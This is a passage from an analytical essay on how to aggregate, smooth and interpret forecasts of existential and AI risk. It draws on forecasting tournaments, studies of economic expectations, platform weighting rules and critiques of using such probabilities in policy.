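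Pushing estimates away from 50% also poses a problem for existential risk. In principle, the forecast should move away from the prior, meaning the probability that people would have given before seeing their separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both put a risk at 1%. Tammet and colleagues give a formula for combining their estimates that accounts for the prior. If the prior was 50%, the evidence greatly lowered both forecasters' estimates, and the combined estimate should be about 0.01%. If the prior was 0.1%, the evidence raised both estimates, and the combined estimate should be about 9%. Nobody knows what prior the members of an existential risk panel share, or whether they share one at all, so even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain.

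The usual advice is to choose γ from a group's past record. For instance, *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* suggests extremizing if the group's earlier pooled forecasts were underconfident, but there is no such record for extinction.

Forecasts from participants who have shared their evidence probably need little extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs very little or none. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise notes that forecasts from close collaborators need less extremizing than forecasts from people with widely different sources. The tournament's participants were more like collaborators, since they had exchanged arguments for four months.

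### Pooling and accuracy on settled questions

The best evidence about pooling from an existential risk project comes from the short-range questions in the 2022 tournament. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. These covered AI progress, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of superforecasters, experts, educated members of the public and two simple algorithms on these questions. One algorithm predicted no change and the other extended the current trend.

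The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. The gain was much larger than the 0.18-standard-deviation gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant.

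Individual forecasters failed to beat either algorithm. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat the trend forecast. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suited the algorithms.

Pooling also did not fix the errors that forecasters in the tournament shared. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the two medians were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of that happening by then. Combining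 the two groups would not have helped much, because they were wrong in the same direction.

Satopää and colleagues studied pooling in the larger tournaments run for the US intelligence community. They used questions that were open for no more than 180 days and forecasts made 30 days before each outcome was known. Averaging the forecasts of untrained people reduced noise enough to improve the Brier score by 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also made forecasts more biased and less informative, which worsened the score by 0.02, leaving a net improvement of 0.05. Trimming the extreme answers removed nearly all the added bias for this group, but made almost no difference for superforecasters.

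They also varied the size of the crowd from 5 to 75 people. With simple averaging, untrained crowds became only slightly more accurate as they grew, and the mean stayed too close to 50%. The formula at the start of this section predicts this pattern when forecasters' errors are correlated.

The simple rule Satopää and colleagues recommend is to average forecasts on the probit scale, which stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100% much as log-odds do. A more complicated Bayesian method did better overall because it was designed to separate noise from differences in information. But it did worse than the probit average when nearly all the forecasters worked in one team, because it treated some of their noise as private knowledge.

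On 856 settled Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median or the mean, with a Brier score of 0.116 compared with 0.121 and 0.122 (lower is better). Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, report another improvement from a median that gives more weight to forecasts made since opinion last appeared to change.

The pooling rules usually give similar answers on ordinary questions, and their scores are close. But their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 12 or more, and we have no outcomes we could use to choose between them.

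### Individuals overreact and the consensus underreacts

A pooled forecast may also be steadier because it responds too slowly to news. The clearest evidence comes from economics. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues studied 22 series of forecasts from two long-running American surveys, each with about 40 professional forecasters at a time. The series covered variables such as growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates.

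For each series, they tested whether a revision predicts the forecast's remaining error:

outcome − new forecast = *a* + *β* × (new forecast − old forecast).

For a rational forecaster, *β* should be zero. If *β* is positive, outcomes tend to exceed the forecast after people have raised it, so they should have raised it more. If *β* is negative, they raised it too much.

For individuals, *β* was negative in 14 of the 22 series, and significantly so in eight. For the consensus (the mean of all the forecasts), it was positive in 17 series, and significantly so in nine. For example, when an individual raised their forecast of nominal economic growth by one percentage point, growth came in 0.22 points below the new forecast on average. When the consensus rose by one point, growth came in 0.56 points above the new consensus.

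Bordalo and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that forecasters have different information. Suppose four pieces of news each justify raising a forecast by one point, and each of four analysts sees only one of them. If they all overreact by half, which is about typical in the paper's model, they each raise their forecasts by 1.5 points. The consensus also rises by 1.5 points, but the four pieces together justify a rise of four. The consensus has therefore underreacted to the news as a whole, even though each analyst overreacted to the piece they saw.

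The pattern has exceptions. Individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates, and the consensus appeared to overreact when forecasting federal government spending.

Random error could produce some of the apparent overreaction. If a forecaster accidentally answers too high, the revision is too large and the outcome tends to fall below the forecast, which makes *β* negative. To check this, Bordalo and colleagues compared errors in forecasts for one quarter with revisions to forecasts for another, and still found strong overreaction. Isolated slips are therefore an unlikely explanation, but errors that affect both forecasts might still be, as when an analyst in an optimistic mood raises both at once. Sung (2021) argues in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* that random errors in processing new information and remembering old information can explain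 the whole pattern.

Whichever explanation is right, averaging economic forecasts removes much of the excess movement in individual forecasts and leaves a consensus that moves too little. It also leaves most of the error. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, estimate that noise makes up 10 to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error, so removing all of it would still leave at least 70%.

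Estimates of existential risk may not follow the same pattern. The consensus underreacts when news is scattered among many people, but much of the news about AI reaches every interested forecaster within days. If they all overreact to the same announcement, so will their average. Satopää and colleagues found that combining people's separate information helped less when the outcome was further away, and the longest horizon they studied was only about two months. A panel estimating the risk by 2100 might therefore overreact to famous events and underreact to technical evidence that only a few of its members understand.

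### Changes in who is pooled

When the same people answer twice, their settled differences of opinion don't affect the change in the mean, because a person who always says 40% adds the same amount both times. When some members are replaced, the mean can move even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a panel has 100 members whose settled opinions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 30 random members are replaced by new ones. With no other noise, the mean will typically move by about 0.8 points. With 25 members and the same rate of turnover, it will typically move by about 1.5 points.

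A larger panel reduces this problem only if the people who leave are typical. If they aren't, the median can shift, as it did in the 2022 tournament. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters, but 0.225% among the 78 who answered a follow-up survey after the tournament. For AI experts, the median was 3% among all 29 and 2% among the 21 who answered the follow-up.

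Within the same set of forecasts from the same tournament, losing ten superforecasters changed the group's median by 0.53 in log-odds, almost as much as the typical sceptic in the 2023 project changed their estimate in eight weeks of argument. A researcher who repeated the survey without those ten and compared the new median with the published 0.38% would have seen a large apparent fall in concern, even if nobody had revised an estimate. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this problem by including only forecasters who had answered both times, and their results did not change.

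Deliberately selecting forecasters can have a larger effect. Hadshar also gives medians for the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. For the top 16 superforecasters, the median risk of extinction from AI was 0.088%, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. For the top five AI experts, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. If a platform gives more weight to members with good scores, its published estimate can move whenever the scores change.

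### Has pooling steadied estimates of existential risk?

No published study seems to have measured how much pooling reduces the volatility of existential risk estimates. The tournament report measured accuracy on short-range questions, and the economic studies used forecasts of quantities about a year ahead.

In the 22 pairs of estimates from the 2023 project on AI risk, a small sample, the sceptics' individual estimates changed by an average of 0.25 percentage points. Their mean fell by only 0.08, so pooling removed about two thirds of the movement. It removed none of the movement among the concerned participants, because every change was downward and none cancelled out.

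The comparison also depends on the choice of scale and pooling rule. Among the sceptics, the median individual change was 0.56 in log-odds, while the group's median estimate changed by about 0.18. In the concerned group, the typical individual change was 0.19, but the group's median estimate changed by 0.29, so the pooled estimate was less steady than a typical member's.

With 11 people on each side, these results are only an illustration. With a larger panel, a researcher could test the effect of pooling properly by drawing many random groups of 1, 5, 25 and 100 members, pooling each group's answers in both surveys, and measuring how the variance of the revisions falls as the groups grow. For a mean, that variance should follow *A* + *B*/*n*, where *B* is the part that differs between people and *A* is the part they share. The test would show how much movement pooling can remove, but not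 whether *A* came from news or from a shared error.

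## Does smoothing estimates over time help?

Smoothing, which combines estimates made at different times, can remove some of the error that everyone in a survey shares. If an alarming news story makes all the respondents gloomier, pooling their answers can't remove the effect, but the mood may have passed by the next survey. Smoothing also makes the estimate slower to respond when the risk really changes, because older estimates don't reflect the latest news.

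### Three ways to weight old answers

The simplest method is a moving average, the mean of the last few answers. Suppose a panel answers 9%, 3%, 3% and 3% in four annual surveys. The average of the latest three answers is 5% in the third year and 3% in the fourth. It falls two percentage points because the 9% has dropped out, even though the panel gave the same answer in both years.

Exponential smoothing avoids these sudden exits by letting old answers fade. Each new smoothed estimate is

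*sₜ* = *wxₜ* + (1 − *w*)*sₜ₋₁*,

where *xₜ* is the newest answer and *w* is its weight. If *w* is 0.5, the newest answer counts for 50%, the one before it for 25% and the one before that for 12.5%. The panel's four answers become 9%, 6%, 4.5% and 3.75%.

The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from imprecise measurements, recalculates the weight on the new answer at every survey by comparing the uncertainty of the current smoothed estimate with the noise in that answer. Suppose the usual weight is 50%, and a quarter of the usual number of people respond one year. If all the noise comes from sampling, its variance is four times as large that year, and the filter gives the new answer a weight of 20%. When the amounts of news and noise stay constant, the weight settles at a fixed value and the filter becomes exponential smoothing.

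### The best weight for the newest answer

That fixed value depends only on *r*, the variance of the news divided by the variance of the noise. Let *P* be the variance of the smoothed estimate's error just after a survey. By the next survey, news has changed the justified estimate, which raises the error variance to *P* + ν². The new answer has an error variance of σ². The filter weights the new answer by the old estimate's share of the total uncertainty:

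*w* = (*P* + ν²) / (*P* + ν² + σ²).

Combining the two leaves an error variance of *wσ*², and once the weight has settled, this must equal *P*. Substituting *wσ*² for *P* gives *w*² + *rw* − *r* = 0, and the positive solution is

*w* = (−*r* + √(*r*² + 4*r*)) / 2.

With *r* at 0.5, the square root is 1.5 and the best weight is 0.5.

| News ÷ noise (*r*) | Best weight on the newest answer | Typical error, compared with using the newest answer alone | Share of a jump still missing after two surveys |
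|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 52% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 86% | 7% |
| 8 | 90% | 95% | 1% |

Smoothing helps a lot only if noise dominates. When *r* is 0.5, it reduces the typical error by 29%, compared with 22% for a moving average of three answers.

Researchers can estimate *r* from the correlation between successive revisions, but the estimate will be imprecise if the panel is small. In the earlier example of 100 people who each answered three times, the best weight on the newest answer could be anywhere from zero to 77%.

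A bad guess can make the smoothed estimate less accurate than the newest answer alone. With a weight of 50%, the variance of the smoothed estimate's error is (1 + *r*)/3 times that of the newest answer's error. Smoothing therefore increases the error once *r* exceeds 2, meaning that news has more than twice the variance of noise. If *r* is 8, the typical error is 1.7 times as large as without smoothing.

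### What the delay costs

Suppose new evidence raises the justified estimate from 5% to 10%, and the panel answers 10% from then on. With a weight of 50%, the smoothed estimate is 7.5% in the first survey after the news, 8.75% in the second and 9.4% in the third. If the survey is annual, an official who acts on risks above 9% will start two years later than if they had used the unsmoothed answers. Smoothing the log-odds instead is even slower for a rise like this one, giving 7.1%, 8.4% and 9.2%.

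Smoothed estimates permanently lag behind a steady trend. If the justified estimate rises by one percentage point a year, exponential smoothing with a weight of 50% runs one year behind, so the published figure is always one point too low. With a weight of 27%, the best value when *r* is 0.1, the figure is 2.7 points too low.

More frequent surveys reduce this delay. Suppose a panel with *r* at 0.5 in an annual survey starts answering every month, with the same noise each time. Only a twelfth as much news arrives between surveys, so the best weight on each new answer drops to 18%. But after twelve monthly surveys the smoothed estimate reflects 91% of any jump, compared with 50% after one annual survey, and its typical error is about 40% smaller. This works only if people's errors are independent from month to month, which they won't be if people remember last month's answer and repeat it.

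### Predictable drift

A smoothed series can move predictably even when the answers behind it do not. Suppose a panel makes no random errors and its estimates have the martingale property, so its current answer of 10% is also the best forecast of its next answer. The published figure is 7.5%, and anyone who knows the smoothing rule can predict that it will rise to 8.75% next time, on average. Successive revisions of the published series have a correlation of 1 − *w*, or +0.5 here. A researcher who had only this series would conclude that the panel was underreacting, although the lag came entirely from the smoothing.

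If the answers do contain noise, smoothing can instead restore the martingale property. Noisy answers break this property because they tend to reverse, and the best weight exactly offsets the expected reversal. With *r* at 0.5, someone who knows only the panel's past answers should expect half of a jump from 5% to 10% to reverse. The right figure to publish is therefore 7.5%, and its expected next revision is zero.

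But people usually have information beyond the numbers. If the panel's estimate rose to 10% because a laboratory published an alarming result, anyone who has read that result has good reason to think the 10% will last. A fixed weight treats this rise the same as one caused by a passing mood. A better rule would give the newest answers more weight after important news and less in quiet periods.

### How platforms weight recent forecasts

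Forecasting platforms face a related problem because their members update at different times. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and takes a weighted median, with the *n*th forecast's weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. With 100 forecasters, the newest 13 forecasts outweigh the other 87, and the oldest 50 together have less than 4% of the weight.

The ranking depends on the order of forecasts, not their age, so on a question with little activity even the newest forecast may be a year old. Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts, but by default only after 10% of the question's lifetime, according to its FAQ. For a question that opened in 2020 and closes in 2100, that is eight years. A forecast of extinction risk made on such a question in 2021 and never updated could still be part of the crowd forecast in 2028.

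The Good Judgment Project dropped old forecasts altogether. Before its last season, the team used data from earlier seasons to choose what share to keep. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that keeping only the newest 20% worked best for ordinary teams. For superforecasters, the best share was 53% when the algorithm averaged log-odds and 73% when it averaged probabilities. Superforecasters updated more often, so their older forecasts were probably less out of date. There were also only a third as many of them, so dropping forecasts would have left a smaller crowd.

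Other projects have used different rules. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a system that kept the newest 40% of forecasts and gave less weight to the older ones among them. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), which reused 694,442 Good Judgment forecasts, gave full weight to the newest 72%. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, treat the choice as a trade-off between using recent information and keeping the crowd large enough. The best cut-off therefore depends on how many people are forecasting and how quickly their answers go out of date.

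### Do these rules improve accuracy?

In two seasons of the tournament, prediction market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports that teams of forecasters beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The researchers made these adjustments together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of favoring recent forecasts.

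Choosing better forecasters helped more than all the adjustments combined. On the last season's 136 questions, a simple average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts had a Brier score 15% lower than the fully adjusted forecast from a group of ordinary forecasters three times as large.

Hassoun and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing weighting rules on 650 Metaculus questions, which stayed open for 145 days on average. The table gives the average Brier score on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

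| Weighting rule | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts equally | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |
| Change-point weighting | 0.137 | 0.140 |

For the median, keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts was no better than weighting them all equally, and exponential decay was worse. With exponential decay, each forecast had 10% less weight than the next newer one, so the newest 20 had 88% of the weight, although questions attracted 893 forecasts on average. This rule may have followed the news closely but lost much of the benefit of a large crowd.

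Change-point weighting did best. For each moment in a question's history, the method calculates the probability that forecasts before and after that moment follow different patterns. It then gives each forecast a weight equal to the probability that the forecast came after the most recent change. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, opinion shifted in early August 2017. Two months later, the method gave weights between 0.8 and 1 to forecasts made after the shift, and less than 0.25 to earlier ones. When opinion has not shifted, the weights stay close to those of ordinary exponential decay.

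The method finds changes in opinion, which are not always responses to real news. Hassoun and colleagues show cases in which the crowd overreacted and the weighted forecast followed it in the wrong direction. An annual survey of existential risk would also give the method very little data, because it would take years to collect enough answers before and after a change. The method might be more useful on a platform with continuous forecasts, though even there the gain over a plain median was small.

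### Averaging one person's guesses

Smoothing can also be applied to one person's estimates. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger in another group, who guessed again three weeks later.

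The largest test of this idea used a competition run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guess won €100,000. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses from three years. They averaged the logarithms of the guesses because a few enormous guesses made the ordinary mean at least four times too high.

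Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy slightly. Averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. Even averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been only as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.6 to 2.1 people.

Part of that benefit came from learning, as people's later guesses tended to be better. After removing this effect, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging endless guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging single guesses from about 1.5 people. They explain the limit by dividing each person's error into random noise, with variance σ², and a personal bias that stays the same from guess to guess, with variance τ². Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging across people reduces both. Endless guesses from one person therefore match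 single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² people. In the competition, τ² was about twice σ², which gives the figure of 1.5.

Averaging two guesses helped more when people waited longer between them. It reduced the squared error by 16 to 18% when the guesses were entered at the same time, and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. The correlation between the guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5, as we'd expect if people forgot their first answer and started again. But people chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, and an earlier replication of Vul and Pashler's study found no benefit from delay.

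People may be able to get some of the benefit without waiting. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* describes a method in which people assume their first estimate is wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Averaging the two gave about half the improvement that averaging in a second person's estimate would have.

Averaging one's own answers would probably improve accuracy even less for existential risk, because people's settled opinions differ so much. With the spread of extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament and a random error of about a factor of three, the formula gives a value of only 1.1 people. If someone always puts the risk a hundred times too high, averaging their answers will make the estimate steadier but leave it about as far off.

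Repeated answers are more useful for tracking change in a fixed panel, where members' lasting biases cancel out. Asking each member twice in every survey, a few weeks apart, would reduce the noise in the panel's revisions as much as doubling its size, if the errors were independent. It would also avoid most of the delay of smoothing across years, because both answers would come from the same survey.

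### When the world changes fast

The case against smoothing is strongest when a lot of news arrives between estimates, as it has in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

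Todd predicted faster AI progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted that AI would score 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before that.

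Todd's explanation is close to a description of smoothing. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. Todd dropped this compromise by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.

Averaging causes especially large errors when a quantity grows exponentially. If the quantity doubles between surveys, exponential smoothing with a weight of 50% gives a figure that is always a third too low. Smoothing the logarithm instead gives half the true value. A forecaster needs to estimate the growth rate and project it forward, which none of these simple averages does.

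Still, Todd's results are weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because the same surge in AI progress affected most of the questions. If progress had returned to its earlier pace in 2025, forecasts halfway between the trends would have predicted too much progress, and forecasts based only on the newest data would have been even further off.

Forecasting AI progress is also different from forecasting extinction. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly, which has proved right, from the prediction that it will transform the world, and asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd, too, notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Forecasts of slow progress therefore underestimated what AI can do but were accurate about its wider economic effects. Extinction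 depends on further steps, including whether people can control advanced systems, and test scores are weak evidence about those steps.

But forecasts of progress affect estimates of extinction and catastrophe. In the earlier calculation from the 2026 panel's two scenarios, raising the probability of rapid progress from 30% to 70% raised the overall risk of an AI catastrophe from 4.4% to 7.6%. A forecaster who moved only halfway, to 50%, would estimate the risk at 6%.

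I would therefore treat the two parts of such an estimate differently. Forecasters can check predictions of AI progress within a year or two, and recent results suggest they should weight new data heavily. The risk of catastrophe at a given speed of progress is much harder to check, and a single year may bring little evidence about it. More of the movement in that part is probably noise, so it is the better candidate for smoothing.

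## Is a steadier estimate more reliable?

Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable if people get about the same result when they take it twice, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Steadier estimates of existential risk are more reliable in this sense, but people who use them mostly want to know whether the estimates are closer to the truth.

Suppose the available evidence supports a 5% risk of some catastrophe. One forecaster says 0.5% every year. Another says 2.5% in some years and 10% in others, for no good reason. In log-odds, the steady forecaster is always off by 2.35, while the erratic one is off by about 0.7 each time. Anyone who saw only their answers would probably trust the steady forecaster, who is less accurate. A forecaster's average squared error is the variance of their answers plus the square of their average error, and repeating the question measures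 only the variance.

Inconsistency limits accuracy. If a forecaster's random errors are independent, the correlation between their answers and the truth over many questions can't exceed the square root of their test-retest correlation. For example, if their test-retest correlation is 0.5, their correlation with the truth can be at most 0.71. But a forecaster who repeats every answer exactly may still do no better than chance.

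### A steady crowd that was wrong about AI

A group's estimates can also be steady and wrong. Participants in the 2022 tournament seldom changed their minds during four months of debate, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities both groups gave to four results that have since occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
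|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about 1 time in 43, so a low forecast for something that happened isn't necessarily a mistake. But all four forecasts erred in the same direction, and they probably reflect one large mistake about the pace of AI progress rather than four separate ones.

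To look for the most trustworthy long-range forecasters, the institute compared forecasters' accuracy on all 38 short-range questions that had known outcomes with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

This result doesn't show that short-run skill is irrelevant. Accuracy over 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and the noise weakens any observed correlation. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.16. The mixture of topics may also have hidden a pattern. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but their median forecasts were further off on hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Someone interested only in AI risk might reasonably give more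 weight to the AI questions, though four related results are limited evidence.

More questions will close in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these problems make the estimates unfit for public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability is not a justification. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, nobody should act on it without seeing their evidence. They don't object to forecasting for research or to guide private decisions.

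They then consider what could justify an estimate. Insurers rely on past frequencies, and their estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the drivers used for comparison, which is good enough for business. But nothing comparable to extinction from AI has ever happened. We can learn almost nothing from past animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

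A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can also estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent theory for AI, because the risk depends on technological progress and governance rather than on a physical system.

That leaves forecasters with personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower. The written explanations contained a lot of speculation, such as an AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally killing everyone.

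### Can a track record identify good judgment?

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust through past accuracy, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million questions with logarithmic scoring, or a trillion with the Brier score.

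These numbers are so large mainly because, in this test, luck on ordinary questions outweighs the tiny difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough with logarithmic scoring. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, their estimates are probably too high, because a true 1% chance would produce that result only 5% of the time.

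We can detect whether forecasters exaggerate the chances of rare events if we have hundreds of similar questions. But skill at judging rare floods or coups may not carry over to extinction. That is a harder problem, because we can't test this however many questions we ask about floods.

### Would the errors lean upward?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue next that averaging can't remove a bias most forecasters share. They expect this bias to be upward because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage caution, since a forecaster who gives a probability of zero receives an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event occurs. Someone unsure of the true probability should report the average of the values they consider possible,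 and the highest values can dominate that average.

The point about scoring is weaker than it looks, because this average is also the right probability to use in a decision. Selection is a more serious concern, but the tournament shows that shared errors can also lead to underestimates, at least on AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, yet the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

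They conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. As one reader objected, that claim about restrictions is a confident judgment about a risk they say nobody can estimate. The reader added that a policy chosen to suit a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high.

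Their argument is most convincing when someone presents a single number without an explanation. It is a weaker reason to ignore every estimate, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a view of how large the risk is.

### Better methods or better explanations?

Researchers disagreed about how to estimate existential risk before the current debate about AI. In their 2020 evaluation, Beard and colleagues found no single best method, and found that researchers often cited figures from poor applications of a method when better applications existed. If so, some estimates are better founded than others, and some of the disagreement between them comes from avoidable mistakes.

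Baum (2020) replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that decision-makers often care less about the final number than about the analysis behind it. Quick calculations are tempting and their flaws are easy to overlook, while careful ones take more work and may still go unused. In a further reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but thought the field could still improve on both.

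Baum's emphasis on the analysis fits Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for explanations, and it would also help readers interpret repeated estimates. Suppose a researcher estimates a 20% chance that a dangerous technology will exist by 2050 and a 10% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe, giving 2% overall. If the total doubles the next year because the first figure has risen to 40%, readers can check whether the technology really has come closer. If the researcher had published only the totals, readers could not tell whether the estimate rose because of new evidence or a change of mood.

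### Decisions that can do without an exact figure

Officials who refuse to look at forecasts still make implicit ones. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made this point to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that debates about AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but participants rarely state how large they think it is. Publishing estimates gives people specific numbers to dispute. Karger also conceded that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

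Many decisions require only a range for the risk. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the precaution costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%, so two groups who put the risk at 0.4% and 3% can both support it. If it costs $20 billion, the break-even risk is 2%, and only the group with the higher estimate can support it.

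A range can also show uncertainty that a single figure would hide. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They warn that journalists and officials tend to turn a range like this into one number, such as its midpoint. The ordinary midpoint is about 3.5% a year, or 30% over a decade, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.08% a year, or less than 1% over a decade. Rowe and Beard conclude that such a high upper bound is itself a reason to pay attention, though some readers might instead decide that nobody knows anything about the risk and ignore it.

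In the 2023 project on AI risk, the sceptical and concerned groups' estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of about 250. But when Karger's team asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Both groups could therefore favour research that would make advanced AI safer whenever it arrived, while disagreeing about how urgently to fund it.

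### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters only for matching another group's median, but its designers also expect it to produce accurate forecasts. The reasoning, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to aim for accuracy too.

That expectation is essential. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. Only the third is useful. The other two stop being equilibria if everyone knows that Anna always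 does the careful modelling and that such work leads people to the same answer.

Karger and colleagues tested the method with 1,284 people, who predicted outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned each person to a group that could win prizes for accuracy, for matching the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of predictions, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

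This is good evidence that the method can motivate people when outcomes are hidden for only a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the superforecasters whom participants tried to match could win prizes for predicting the real outcomes, and no panel can have that incentive when the question is about extinction. Forecasters would be rewarded only for agreement, and this would produce accurate forecasts only if they had evidence that led them towards the truth.

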